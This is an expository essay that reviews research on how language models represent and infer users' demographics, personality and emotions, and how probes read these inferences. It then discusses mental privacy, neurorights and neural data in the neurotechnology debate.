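For their other main result, Holmov and colleagues trained some ordinary probes on conversations that begin with an explicit cue, such as a user mentioning that they don't have much money before asking why tax returns are mandatory, and others on the study's main conversations. They scored the probes using macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives every category equal weight. In Llama, the probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.99 on new conversations of the same kind but 0.43 on the main conversations, where chance is about 0.34. The probes trained on the main conversations scored 0.70 there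 and 0.72 on the explicit cues.

The drop from 0.99 to 0.43 is a reason to be cautious about probes trained on stated traits, including those of Neplenbroek and colleagues. But it somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the source of the correct answer changed along with the text. The correct answer was what the user had declared in the explicit conversations, but what the model had answered to multiple-choice questions in the others. Roughly a quarter of the model's answers differed from the majority when the wording and order of the options changed. In addition, about 31,000 of the 58,000 main conversations were adversarial prompts rather than everyday chat, added to include rarer kinds of user.

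### From the user's cues to the reply

Steering shows that a representation *can* change a reply. For this to happen in a normal conversation, a cue from the user must change the representation, and that change must then alter the reply.

A year after their dashboard study, Chen, Wu and colleagues tested both links in *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025). They used *causal mediation analysis*, which tests whether a cause works through an intermediate step. For the first link, they used probes to measure how users' traits affected the activations, and deleted single words from users' messages to see how much the probe's score changed. For the second, they shifted the activations along the probe's direction and compared the replies to 120 requests.

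Shifting the activations had the same effect as stating the trait in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues gradually raised the user's apparent socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the chatbot suggested rose too. This graded response is better evidence than a single changed reply, because crudely disturbing the activations would be unlikely to produce it. They conclude that the mediation analysis "suggests" a causal role, and call the analysis delicate because other features of a conversation vary with the user's traits.

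Their caution is reasonable, because the two links could both hold even if the cue normally affects the response without going through the representation. A mention of grandchildren might raise the probe's "older adult" score and, separately, lead the model to suggest family holidays. Artificially raising the score might also lead the model to suggest family holidays. To test whether the original suggestion depended on the representation, researchers have to keep the cue in the conversation and remove the representation.

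In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested this with film recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with cues associated with a group and the other with neutral details. Neither conversation named the group, and both ended with a request for five films. The researchers subtracted the neutral conversation's activations from the cued conversation's to find the internal change that the cues had caused.

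In general, the larger this change, the more the recommendations shifted. For cues associated with Black users, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across five models. Cues associated with white users had no significant effect on any model's recommendations, and the correlations for those cues were weak. These correlations alone don't show that the change caused the shift in recommendations, since a strong cue could affect the activations and the recommendations separately.

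As each of the three smaller models wrote its answer, Yan and colleagues therefore subtracted the part of its activations that pointed in the average cue direction. This could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than instructing the model to ignore demographics. That instruction sometimes increased stereotyping. When a conversation contained cues for two traits, removing the influence of just one worked only for some models and traits.

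Removing a representation can also have no effect even when the model uses it. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) studied a different property, whether a model agrees with the position in a user's request. Steering along the direction for agreement changed the replies, but deleting the direction did not, probably because the model also encodes the same information elsewhere. A removal that changes nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the model ignores a trait. Yan and colleagues' removals did change some recommendations, which is good evidence that those recommendations depended on the removed signal.

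*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed attempt to follow the chain. The researchers trace a *circuit*, the small set of neurons that contribute most to a particular output. In their example, a user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for a Wikipedia fact box. The researchers write the beginning of the answer, up to the gender field, and the model fills in "Male". They then estimate how much each neuron contributed to that word.

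One neuron in layer 24 separated the male users from the others perfectly. Arora and colleagues estimate that it accounted for about 5 per cent of the output score when the user was male and 1 per cent otherwise. But its automatically generated description refers to markers of gender in text, so the neuron may help the model write a gender word without representing the user. The researchers steered neurons in another task, about US state capitals, but report no steering for gender. They call the fact-box task relatively contrived because it forces the model to put a guess into words.

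They also found that the model's inferences about users don't appear at a fixed token position. A probe that reads only one position, such as the end of the user's last message, may therefore miss an inference that the model represents at another.

### What this means for a probe score

The interventions show that, at least for some demographic traits in openly available models, something in the activations both varies with the user and affects the answer. Pushing activations in a direction associated with a trait changes replies in the expected way more often than a random push does, and removing such a signal can undo the effect of a cue. Garg's results left open the possibility that a user-trait probe detects only words that the language model has passed along, but the interventions make that hard to defend as a general account of user models.

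Steering doesn't settle whether the steered direction represents the *user* or only the topic, as in the conversations about Asian food. Strengthening a direction for old age as a topic would also produce advice about pensions and gentle exercise. One way to tell the difference would be to steer a model towards "older adult" and have the user ask for a present for a ten-year-old nephew. If the model suggested a toy and explained in more detail how to order it online, it would be treating the giver as old. A suggestion of a large-print crossword book would mean that the steering had changed the topic rather than the model's picture of the user.

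Successfully steering a model on one trait also doesn't show that it uses what it represents about another. Researchers have steered Llama on gender, but that lends little support to a probe for anxiety. The evidence from real conversations, where a user's true trait and the model's belief about it can differ, is limited to gender in one small model. A few of Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes, such as emotional state, concern the user's mind, but the average flip rates hide large differences between attributes.

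Suppose a company runs a well-tested anxiety probe on Alice's request for sick leave and gets a score of 0.9. Even if past steering experiments showed that the probe's direction can make a model's drafts more apologetic, the apologetic tone of Alice's draft might come from the conventions of writing to a manager. The company would have to repeat the experiment on her conversation to find out whether the direction affected her draft, and even a clear result wouldn't show that Alice had been anxious.

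## Which inferences about a user concern the mind

Most of the probes described so far predict a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, partly because these are easy to check. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 forum post, tested how well GPT-3.5 could guess demographic facts about people from their dating-profile essays. The researchers chose these facts because existing datasets paired them with people's writing. Mental privacy concerns how well a model can infer someone's personality, trust or beliefs. The researchers thought this mattered much more, but it was harder to measure.

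### Four kinds of attribute

A *demographic attribute* is a fact about a person's body, history or place in society, such as age or income. A *psychological trait* is a lasting tendency to think, feel or behave in a certain way. Psychologists usually measure five broad traits, the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low mood). A *passing mental state* is a temporary condition, such as fear, boredom or drowsiness. An *attitude with content* is a belief, intention or piece of knowledge about something, such as Alice's belief that her manager doubts her illness.

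Chandler (2025), in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, uses "mental state" in its everyday sense, which includes perceptions, emotions, attention, desires, memories and thoughts. That covers passing states and most attitudes but not traits. Horiuchi's wider term, *mental-state attribution*, includes traits. It refers to an output, such as a score or label, that someone treats as evidence about a particular person's mental states or psychological dispositions. A demographic label doesn't qualify just because it correlates with a disposition, and a score that qualifies still does if a company renames it "engagement" or "risk".

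Asking what would make a label false helps sort it into one of the four kinds. "Female" is demographic because it is false of any user who isn't a woman, whatever that user is thinking. A label for users who are questioning their gender would concern the mind. "Low income" is also demographic, since it is false of a user who earns well. "Worried about money" concerns the mind, since it can be true of a rich user and false of a poor one. But if a lender's chatbot uses "low income" as a sign that someone is desperate enough to accept a bad loan, the lender is using a demographic label to attribute a mental state.

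"Novice programmer" could mean that the user started last month, which is a fact about their history, or that they don't understand loops, which is a fact about their knowledge. A chatbot needs the second fact to decide how much to explain. "Anxious" might describe the user's current mood or their temperament. A probe trained on single conversations labelled as anxious or calm supports only claims about current mood.

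"Distrusts AI" describes an attitude with content, even if the user has held it for years. "Intends harm" does too, and it is probably the hardest of these labels to check, since people with harmful plans have a reason to lie about them. Harmful intent is also easy to confuse with a property of the text. A nurse and a poisoner could ask about lethal doses in the same words, and a probe that detects dangerous requests would flag both.

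Habits and preferences fall outside the four kinds. *Mind Modeling* (2026), a proposal for personalised assistants, treats them as evidence for hypotheses about the user's beliefs, goals and emotions. For example, impatience is one possible explanation for a user's habit of asking for short answers.

### Beliefs and intentions in the activations

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* sorts what models represent about users into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with subcategories. Emotion is a passing state here, and the other three are attitudes with content. The study found that the activations encode these as coherent low-dimensional subspaces. A subspace combines several directions in the activations, each of which can record only more or less of one thing. The representations did not reduce to one generic "user" direction, so a probe that gives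 a single number for a user's emotion probably discards part of what the model encodes.

Work on beliefs has mostly used fictional characters. In a typical story, a woman leaves her keys in a drawer and her son moves them to a shelf while she is out. The reader knows the keys are on the shelf, but the woman still believes they are in the drawer. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) ran such stories through two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained linear probes on their attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Some probes could be used to predict whether a statement was true according to the character, and others whether it was true according to the all-knowing reader. Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' answers, including on kinds of question the probes had not been trained on.

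The models represented the reader's view more strongly than the character's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that representations of other people's beliefs are sensitive to changes in the prompt that shouldn't matter, while those of the all-knowing view are fairly stable. This makes it harder to read users' beliefs this way. The stories also make clear what the character has and hasn't seen, which a chatbot's user rarely does.

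Moral and political outlooks raise a related difficulty. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) found overlapping activations for statements expressing moral nihilism and utilitarianism, which are very different views. The activations for conservatism and liberalism were more distinct.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* decoded the average of its user vectors and found that the models' default user was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. Only "benign" had high confidence, at 0.98. A reading of a user's intentions as benign may therefore depend little on what the user wrote.

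### Whose emotion a probe detects

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions from each result. This gave one direction, or *emotion vector*, per word.

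The vectors respond to meaning as well as wording. In one test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers within the user's cheerful message, because it was tracking the danger of the situation. A company that logged this reading as the user's emotion would record terror in someone who felt fine.

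The vectors also aren't specific to the user. In written dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. Both sets stayed much the same when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human and the assistant. Whether a reading describes Alice's emotion therefore depends on which set of directions the company uses and whose turn it is to speak.

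Sofroniew and colleagues then tried to find a lasting record of how a speaker feels, including feelings the speaker doesn't show. In new dialogues where a character hid an emotion, their probe identified the right emotion out of 15 in 76 per cent of cases, against about 7 per cent by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little recognisable emotional content, and the researchers suspect it had learned quirks of its training dialogues. If Claude tracks a speaker's mood, it may do so by attending to earlier tokens when the mood becomes relevant.

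An anxiety probe could also be detecting emotion in general. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that models have separable mechanisms for detecting that a text is emotional, in early layers, and for identifying the emotion, in middle to late layers. A probe trained to separate anxious messages from neutral ones could succeed using only the early mechanism, and would then flag angry and grieving users too. Its training data should include those users' messages as negative examples.

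### From a person's mind to a score

Suppose Alice is worried, and a company's probe labels her anxious. Her worry affected her words, the language model formed an estimate from those words, and the probe produced an estimate of the model's estimate. An error at any of these steps can make the label wrong.

Alice's words may not reflect her mental state. Chandler notes that people hide their mental states for fear of stigma, lack insight into them (a drowsy driver may not notice being drowsy) or are mistaken about them. Alice is also writing for her manager to read, so she may sound calmer or more apologetic than she is.

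The language model's estimate then relies on patterns in many other people's writing, and those patterns may not fit her. Chandler calls this the *group-to-individual* problem. Brain imaging has the same problem, because researchers often find a pattern across a group of volunteers and apply it to one person.

The probe adds errors of its own, often from its training labels. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) trained probes for seven emotional categories on labels from a language model instead of human annotators. The accuracy of such probes measures agreement with another model's reading of the text, and nobody asked the writers how they felt. If both models misread people like Alice in the same way, the test will score the misreading as correct.

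The probe's errors also compound the language model's. If the model is right about whether users are anxious 80 per cent of the time, and the probe matches the model's estimate 90 per cent of the time, the probe is right about the users 74 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The second term covers cases where the two errors cancel out. The calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated.

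Reading a model is easier than reading a brain in one respect, because a researcher can record every activation exactly. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes were inspired by a method for decoding functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Blood flow is an imperfect guide to what neurons are doing. But exact recording improves only the last step, reading the model, and can't recover what Alice left out of her message.

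### How well text reveals personality

Researchers can check inferred traits against people's answers to established personality questionnaires. They usually report a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the inferred and self-reported scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise together in a straight line. In an early result that Horiuchi cites, Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate Big Five personality traits from Facebook posts. The mean correlation was .29, so the estimates accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in self-reports.

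In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) studied live chats in which 566 people each sent 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot. The accuracy of the personality inferences depended heavily on the chatbot's instructions. It was highest when the chatbot was told to draw out the user's personality without letting them know, and lowest when it was simply a helpful assistant. Users found the covert assessment about as pleasant and natural as a chat in which the bot was only getting to know them.

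In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used interviews with 518 people, averaging nearly 3,000 words. They compared prompting a model for personality scores with *fine-tuning* one (training it further) on transcripts paired with questionnaire results. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance of correctly telling which of two random people scores higher on a trait, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

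| Text and method | Correlation | Right order for two people |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (mean) | .29 | 59% |
| Chat with an ordinary assistant, GPT-4 (mean) | .117 | 54% |
| Getting-acquainted chat, GPT-4 (mean) | .218 | 57% |
| Chat that draws out personality, GPT-4 (mean) | .443 | 65% |
| Interview, prompted GPT-5 mini (best trait) | .158 | 55% |
| Interview, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, conscientiousness | .718 | 75% |
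| Interview, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, openness | −.138 | 46% |

The two fine-tuned figures come from the better of two training runs. Agreeableness reached .631 in that run, so fine-tuning worked far better than prompting for some traits. Part of the gain may come from the sample, which pooled firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, students and others from studies with different interview questions. If these groups differ in average conscientiousness, a model could do well by recognising a firefighter and predicting the firefighters' average. Testing the model within a single group would show how much it had learned about individuals.

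The length of the text matters too. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) found that most correlations on the same interviews fell below .06 when a prompted model was given only 100 tokens, which is longer than many sick-leave requests. Repeated runs gave very similar scores, so a model can be consistent without being accurate. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes a study of ChatGPT-4 in which the model's stated confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy.

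Prompting has worked better on more personal material. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used seven commercial models to score people's personalities from their video diaries and spoken streams of thought. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as or better than established benchmarks did, such as ratings by people who know the person. The sample was small (just over 160 people), and the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* notes that the study didn't directly compare the models with friends or family.

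*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) provides the evidence closest to everyday chatbot use. Cögendez and colleagues collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained classifiers to sort users into three levels of each personality trait. The classifiers beat chance in several cases, and their accuracy on extraversion was 44 per cent above the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the top accuracy was 61 per cent and that longer histories helped. The classifiers did well on agreeableness and emotional stability but poorly on conscientiousness, the trait predicted best from interviews after fine-tuning. A model's success at inferring a trait from one kind of text is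 therefore weak evidence that it can do so from another.

All these figures measure agreement with people's self-reports, which are not quite the same as their personalities. The figures also come from models or classifiers that read text, so they measure what can be inferred from the text, not what a probe could find in a chatbot's activations.

### Reverse inference and base rates

In a brain-imaging experiment, researchers might make volunteers anxious and record the resulting pattern of activity. *Reverse inference* means concluding from that pattern that someone is anxious. Chandler points out that this works only if the pattern is specific to anxiety. If excitement or effort produces it too, the conclusion may be false even though the original experiment was sound.

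Probes have the same problem. A probe that flags nearly all anxious users may also flag a novelist writing a nervous character or a father asking how to help his anxious daughter.

How often a probe's positive reading is right depends on three numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of people in a given mental state whom the probe flags, *specificity* is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag, and the *base rate* is how common the state is. Suppose 5 per cent of users are anxious, and a probe has 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity. Among 1,000 users, 50 are anxious and the probe flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who are not anxious. Of the 135 flagged users, 40 are anxious, so a positive reading is right about 30 per cent of the time.

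*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* writes out the same reasoning for brain imaging using Bayes' theorem. For the probe, the theorem becomes:

chance that a flagged user is anxious = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ share of all users flagged

With the numbers above, this is (0.8 × 0.05) ÷ 0.135, or 0.30. The base rate has to come from the setting where the test is used. On a counselling service where 40 per cent of users are anxious, the same probe's positive readings would be right 84 per cent of the time, if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

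Alice's score of 0.9 needs the same correction. Suppose the company trained its probe on equal numbers of anxious and calm conversations, and that nine in ten conversations in that set with her score were anxious. If only 5 per cent of the chatbot's users are anxious, the chance that she is one of them is about 32 per cent.

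## What mental privacy means in the debate on neurotechnology

If a company labels Alice anxious, she may feel that her state of mind is none of its business, whether or not the label is right. She would be objecting to a loss of mental privacy, an idea that comes from a debate about *neurotechnology*. The term covers devices that record or alter nervous system activity, such as brain scanners, electrode headsets and implants. Participants disagree about whether mental privacy protects data from the brain or information about the mind. The better arguments for mental privacy favour protecting information about the mind.

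### Two definitions

The expression "mental privacy" is older than the debate on neurotechnology. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) cites a 1990 *Star Trek* novel in which Captain Kirk wants a telepath to search visitors' minds for a spy, and an assistant reminds him that citizens have an inalienable right to mental privacy.

Ienca recounts in *On Neurorights* (2021) that before academics proposed a right to mental privacy, legal writers in the early 2000s argued for a related idea, *cognitive liberty*, the right to control one's own consciousness. In 2017 Ienca and Andorno took this up and added rights to mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, which protects one's identity from outside alteration. Their right to mental privacy covers any information about a person's brain that a device records and that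 then circulates digitally. It extends to signals outside conscious control, and to the brain activity itself as well as the records of it.

Later that year Rafael Yuste, Sara Goering and colleagues published a more policy-focused article in *Nature*. They argued that people should have the ability and the right to keep their neural data private, and that international treaties should protect this. Wajnerman Paz (2021), in *Is Mental Privacy a Component of Personal Identity?*, describes the rules that came out of this work. Under these rules, nobody could collect brain data without explicit permission, and nobody could sell them, but people could donate them for altruistic purposes, as they can donate organs.

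In *Mental privacy*, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste (2025) define mental privacy as the protection of a person's mental activity. But the safeguards they propose apply to neural data, which they define as any data that neurotechnological devices collect.

The debate uses two definitions of mental privacy. On the *neural-data definition*, it is protection against others collecting, using or sharing data from a person's nervous system without consent. On the *mental-information definition*, it is protection against others obtaining information about a person's mental states without consent, whatever they infer it from. Ienca uses both in the same article, first describing mental privacy as a right over brain data, then saying that it covers mental information "however collected or inferred" and that *neuroprivacy* is the term for neural data. A more recent account, *Neurorights* (2026), explicitly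 includes inferences about mental states.

### Neighbouring rights

Suppose Alice's employer wants its staff to wear headsets that record brain activity and can stimulate the brain with a weak current. The employer could breach several rights.

| Right | What it protects against | A breach in Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | Compulsion to use neurotechnology, or a ban on using it | The employer makes the headset a condition of her job |
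| Mental privacy | Unwanted access to her mental life | It uses the recordings to find out that she is bored |
| Mental integrity | Unauthorised and harmful changes to her brain activity | It secretly stimulates her brain, which damages her concentration |
| Freedom of thought | Coercion over what she thinks or believes | It pressures her to give up a political conviction |

A commentary in Discover magazine compares mental privacy to "read access" on a computer and the other rights in Ienca and Andorno's proposal to "write access". The comparison makes the rights easier to remember, but it is a little too simple, because Alice's liberty to refuse the headset also protects her from read access.

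Some definitions of mental integrity overlap with privacy. For Ienca and Andorno, an intervention threatens mental integrity only if it manipulates neural signals and causes harm, so merely recording Alice's boredom would not threaten it. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (2023) describes a wider definition by Andrea Lavazza, under which reading or spreading someone's mental states without consent, in order to influence that person, breaches mental integrity.

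### Why freedom of thought is absolute

The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* that no such balancing applies to the *forum internum*, the inner part of freedom of thought, which covers holding and changing one's thoughts and beliefs. States may limit only the outward expression of a religion or belief.

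Information about one person often matters to other people, as when a court may need to know what a witness saw. But a belief that someone keeps to themselves matters much less to others, so a state has little reason not to protect it. Lawyers have also long regarded free thought as a condition of other freedoms, since freedom of speech is worth little to someone who can't form their own views.

Absolute protection has also required few trade-offs in practice. Ligthart and colleagues point out that the law has always assumed that nobody could reveal or alter thoughts directly. *How to deal with mind-reading technologies* (Andorno and Lavazza, 2023) introduces the subject with a passage from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in which Julia makes the same assumption. She believes that the Thought Police can make people say anything but "can't get inside you".

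The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thinks that if brain scanners can reveal thoughts, mental privacy should be absolute. He would forbid anyone to probe an unwilling person's mind, even with a court order. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste argue that if thought is inviolable, the data from which others can infer it should be inviolable as well. But this argument would also stop investigators from inferring thoughts from a diary or a tapped telephone call, and stop the law from obliging witnesses to report their memories truthfully. Few people think that all of these practices violate freedom of thought.

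Ienca and Andorno treat mental privacy as a right with limits. They see some reason to allow a court to order a brain scan when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime. They leave open whether such a scan would amount to forcing suspects to testify against themselves.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as a thought, which the European Court of Human Rights has never defined. It has said that Article 9, which protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, covers views with a certain "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Alice's political convictions would probably qualify, but her boredom might not. Some scholars want to include emotions, dreams and trivial thoughts, such as which film to watch. A wider category would make it harder to keep the protection absolute, because ordinary questioning in court would start to breach it.

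### Reading a brain and reading a mind

Reading a brain is different from reading a mind. A scan can find a tumour without revealing what the patient is thinking, and a friend can notice that you are upset without any data from your brain. Psychologists call what the friend does mind-reading. *Neurorights versus externalism about mental content* (2025) distinguishes this everyday sense from the science-fiction one, in which a device simply displays someone's thoughts. The phrase "mind-reading technology" tends to suggest the science-fiction sense, although the machines work by inference, as the friend does.

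Ienca and Andorno describe an experiment in which volunteers privately decided whether to add or subtract two numbers. Researchers predicted their choices from brain activity with 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers had set both options in advance, so the method could not have revealed unrelated thoughts.

Newer systems are less restricted. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report that researchers combined brain scans with AI to reconstruct the gist, and some of the exact wording, of stories people were listening to. Implants have decoded the attempted speech of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes paralysis, with up to 97.5 per cent accuracy. A system trained on 175 hours of recordings from outside the skull identified almost half of 512 spoken phrases. Stories people hear and words they try to say are still easier to decode than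 private opinions, because researchers know or can find out what the person heard or tried to say.

*Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology* (2020) discusses the *cerebroscope*, an imaginary device that records every neuron in the brain, millisecond by millisecond. The neuroscientist Steven Rose argues that nobody could tell from such a recording that the person was seeing a red bus, because the meaning of the activity depends on how that person's brain developed. He argues that the device would need to have recorded the person's whole neural and hormonal history. Rose is right that being able to record brain activity doesn't mean being able to interpret it, but his standard seems too strict, since the story decoder worked without any life histories.

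In *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading*, Mecacci and Haselager (2017) propose criteria for assessing threats to mental privacy. These include how accurate and informative a reading is, and whether someone could conceal it or impose it. A crude reading that an employer can impose may be a bigger problem than an accurate one that requires a willing volunteer to lie still in a scanner.

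### Are neural data special?

People constantly infer what others think and feel, usually without asking. Ryberg (2017), in *Neuroscience, Mind Reading, and Mental Privacy*, uses this fact to object to the claim that brain scanning violates a right to mental privacy. If you see someone eat a biscuit and hear her deny it a minute later, you know she is lying, but you have not violated her rights. Anyone who thinks that a scanner would violate her right to mental privacy has to identify a morally relevant difference between the two cases, and Ryberg finds none that works. He accepts that forced brain reading may be wrong, but doubts that a right to mental privacy can explain why.

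The most common answer is that neural data are especially revealing. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste say such data can reveal thoughts, memories, emotions, personality and health, among other things, and can help forecast behaviour. Neural data can also identify people. In one experiment, a computer told 45 volunteers apart with 94 per cent accuracy from their brains' responses to acronyms such as "FBI" and "DVD".

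Ryberg replies that ordinary observation can reveal the same kinds of things, so the difference could only be in the amount, and any limit on the amount, such as allowing two minutes of mind reading but not two and a half, would be arbitrary. This is not a strong objection, because following a stranger for an hour is worse than glancing at them, even though nobody can name the minute at which it becomes wrong.

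Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, asks what makes neural data different from search histories, bank records or phone location data, and calls the belief that they must be different *neuroexceptionalism*. A headset that detects only whether its wearer is relaxed reveals less than a year of searches. Ligthart and colleagues similarly doubt that a person's recognition of a particular gun is more personal than their ethnic origin, which a DNA test can disclose. Defenders of neuroexceptionalism can answer that decoders are improving and may reveal thoughts that people never type or say. That would be a good reason to protect data that reveal such thoughts, but not to give every brain recording the same protection.

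Ienca and Andorno call their most distinctive argument the *inception problem*. They say brain data is hard to separate from its source, the person's own neural activity, so the law has to protect the source too. Ligthart and colleagues question this, since a record of a brain state is not the brain state. They add that genetic information seems just as hard to separate from its source, and that European courts handle it under the ordinary right to privacy. Ienca and Andorno also warn that someone could breach mental privacy by opening a stored recording when the person is absent. This weakens their own case, because a recording that can be copied and opened elsewhere is separate from its source in the way that matters here.

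The comparison with organs fails for a similar reason. Bublitz points out that a person who sells a kidney no longer has it, but data can be copied. He sees nothing wrong with a games company buying recordings from the brain's movement areas to improve its games' controls.

A more convincing argument is that brain recording can weaken the control people ordinarily have over what they disclose. Ienca and Andorno describe privacy as an ability to filter information as well as a right. Brain signals can bypass this filter because many are involuntary and people may not know what a recording contains. Ryberg objects that people can't stop themselves blushing either, and that a person in a scanner can ruin the images by moving her tongue.

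*The Autonomous Mind* (2019) replies that humans evolved an ability to hide their thoughts alongside the ability to read other people's. For example, adults detect children's lies only slightly more often than chance. A technology that made people much better at reading thoughts but no better at hiding them would upset this balance. Ryberg's example of blushing doesn't refute this, because people who occasionally lose control of their faces can still keep most of their thoughts private. The fact that current scanners need cooperation isn't very reassuring either. Chandler notes that a company can obtain cooperation by offering cheaper insurance or making it a condition of employment, and some patients need a device that records their brain activity.

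However, the balance argument applies beyond the brain. *The Autonomous Mind* extends it to "behavior-reading", and a method that revealed someone's hidden feelings from the way they walk would upset the balance just as much.

Another reason for caution is that brain data may later reveal more than it was collected to show. A scan made to test whether a suspect recognises a knife may record activity across the whole brain, and someone might later extract a medical risk or a sexual preference from it. Ligthart and colleagues compare this with the cell samples that police take for DNA profiles. The European Court of Human Rights has held that merely keeping such samples interferes with private life, even though the police use only a small part of the information in them. The risk is greater when people have little say over what happens to their data. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste cite a review which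 found that 29 of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies kept unrestricted rights to access their customers' neural data.

Bublitz warns against basing law on speculation, and notes that strict rules on neural data could obstruct useful research. The cell-sample ruling also suggests that existing privacy law can deal with information that nobody has extracted yet. *Neurotechnological Applications and the Protection of Mental Privacy* similarly concludes that neural data may be unique without requiring new kinds of protection. Ligthart and colleagues think that witness statements, unlike scans, cannot normally be reinterpreted later to extract new information. That is doubtful now that language models can estimate personality traits from interview transcripts, as they did in the studies in the previous section.

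### The argument from identity

Wajnerman Paz argues that mental privacy matters in a deeper way, because it is part of how people become who they are. He starts from the psychologist Irwin Altman's theory that privacy means regulating a boundary with other people, by controlling both what one tells them and what one takes in from them. He adds the view that a person's identity is a story about themselves that they work out with others. For example, a woman who describes herself as a musician might find that her family doesn't take this seriously. She could then play them more of her music, look for friends who see her as she does, or revise her story. Each response involves deciding what to share and whom to listen to. A device that discloses what she has decided not to share exposes her secrets and also interferes with how she forms her identity.

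In *Brain Privacy, Intimacy, and Authenticity*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2017) argues that people could preserve important parts of their inner and social lives even if everyone could read everyone else's mind. A friend and a taxi driver might both know about your sexual fantasies, but you would discuss them only with the friend. Intimacy would depend on what people acknowledge to each other rather than on who knows what. He also expects people would feel less ashamed of their thoughts if they saw that others had similar ones. Facts about a person's mind would still need interpreting, so she could keep persuading others to accept her own account of herself.

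This is a good reply to the claim that identity *requires* secrecy. It has less force in the cases that worry people most, where an employer or a state can read others without being read in return. Lippert-Rasmussen acknowledges that such inequalities are objectionable, but treats them as a problem of power rather than privacy. Under either description, a person trying out a new account of herself may need some protection from people with power over her.

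The identity argument still doesn't show that brain data need special treatment. Altman's theory is about privacy in general, and the musician could suffer the same interference if her sister published her letters.

### A diary, a polygraph, a face and a scan

Suppose Alice's manager secretly reads her diary and learns that she dreads coming to work. Under the neural-data definition, this does not breach her mental privacy because nobody has recorded her brain, although the manager now knows more about her mind than most headsets could reveal. Under the mental-information definition, it does. That definition also fits an old idea of privacy. Bublitz quotes an 1890 article by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis on people's right to decide how far to communicate their "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions". Lippert-Rasmussen argues that minds extend beyond brains. On that view,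 a diary that Alice relies on to remember her life might even be part of her mind.

A polygraph records signs such as blood pressure and heart rate while someone answers questions. Ienca and Andorno count it as an early threat to mental privacy, but a lesser one than brain scanning because it is inaccurate and relies on indirect signs. Functional MRI is also indirect, though, since it relies on blood flow. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste count some signals from outside the brain as neural data, such as the muscle signals that reveal an intended movement, but it is unclear whether a polygraph's readings would qualify. Under the mental-information definition, this doesn't matter, because the only question is whether the examiner learns something about the person's mind.

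Chandler sees a threat to mental privacy whenever people make decisions about someone because they believe an inference about that person's mind is justified, even if the inference is wrong. Her main example is "brain mapping", a test for whether a suspect recognises details of a crime, which India's criminal justice system has used since at least 2002 despite strong criticism from forensic experts. If a polygraph wrongly marks an honest suspect as a liar, the examiner learns nothing true about her, so calling this a loss of privacy stretches the term, although the false result may harm her more than a true one would.

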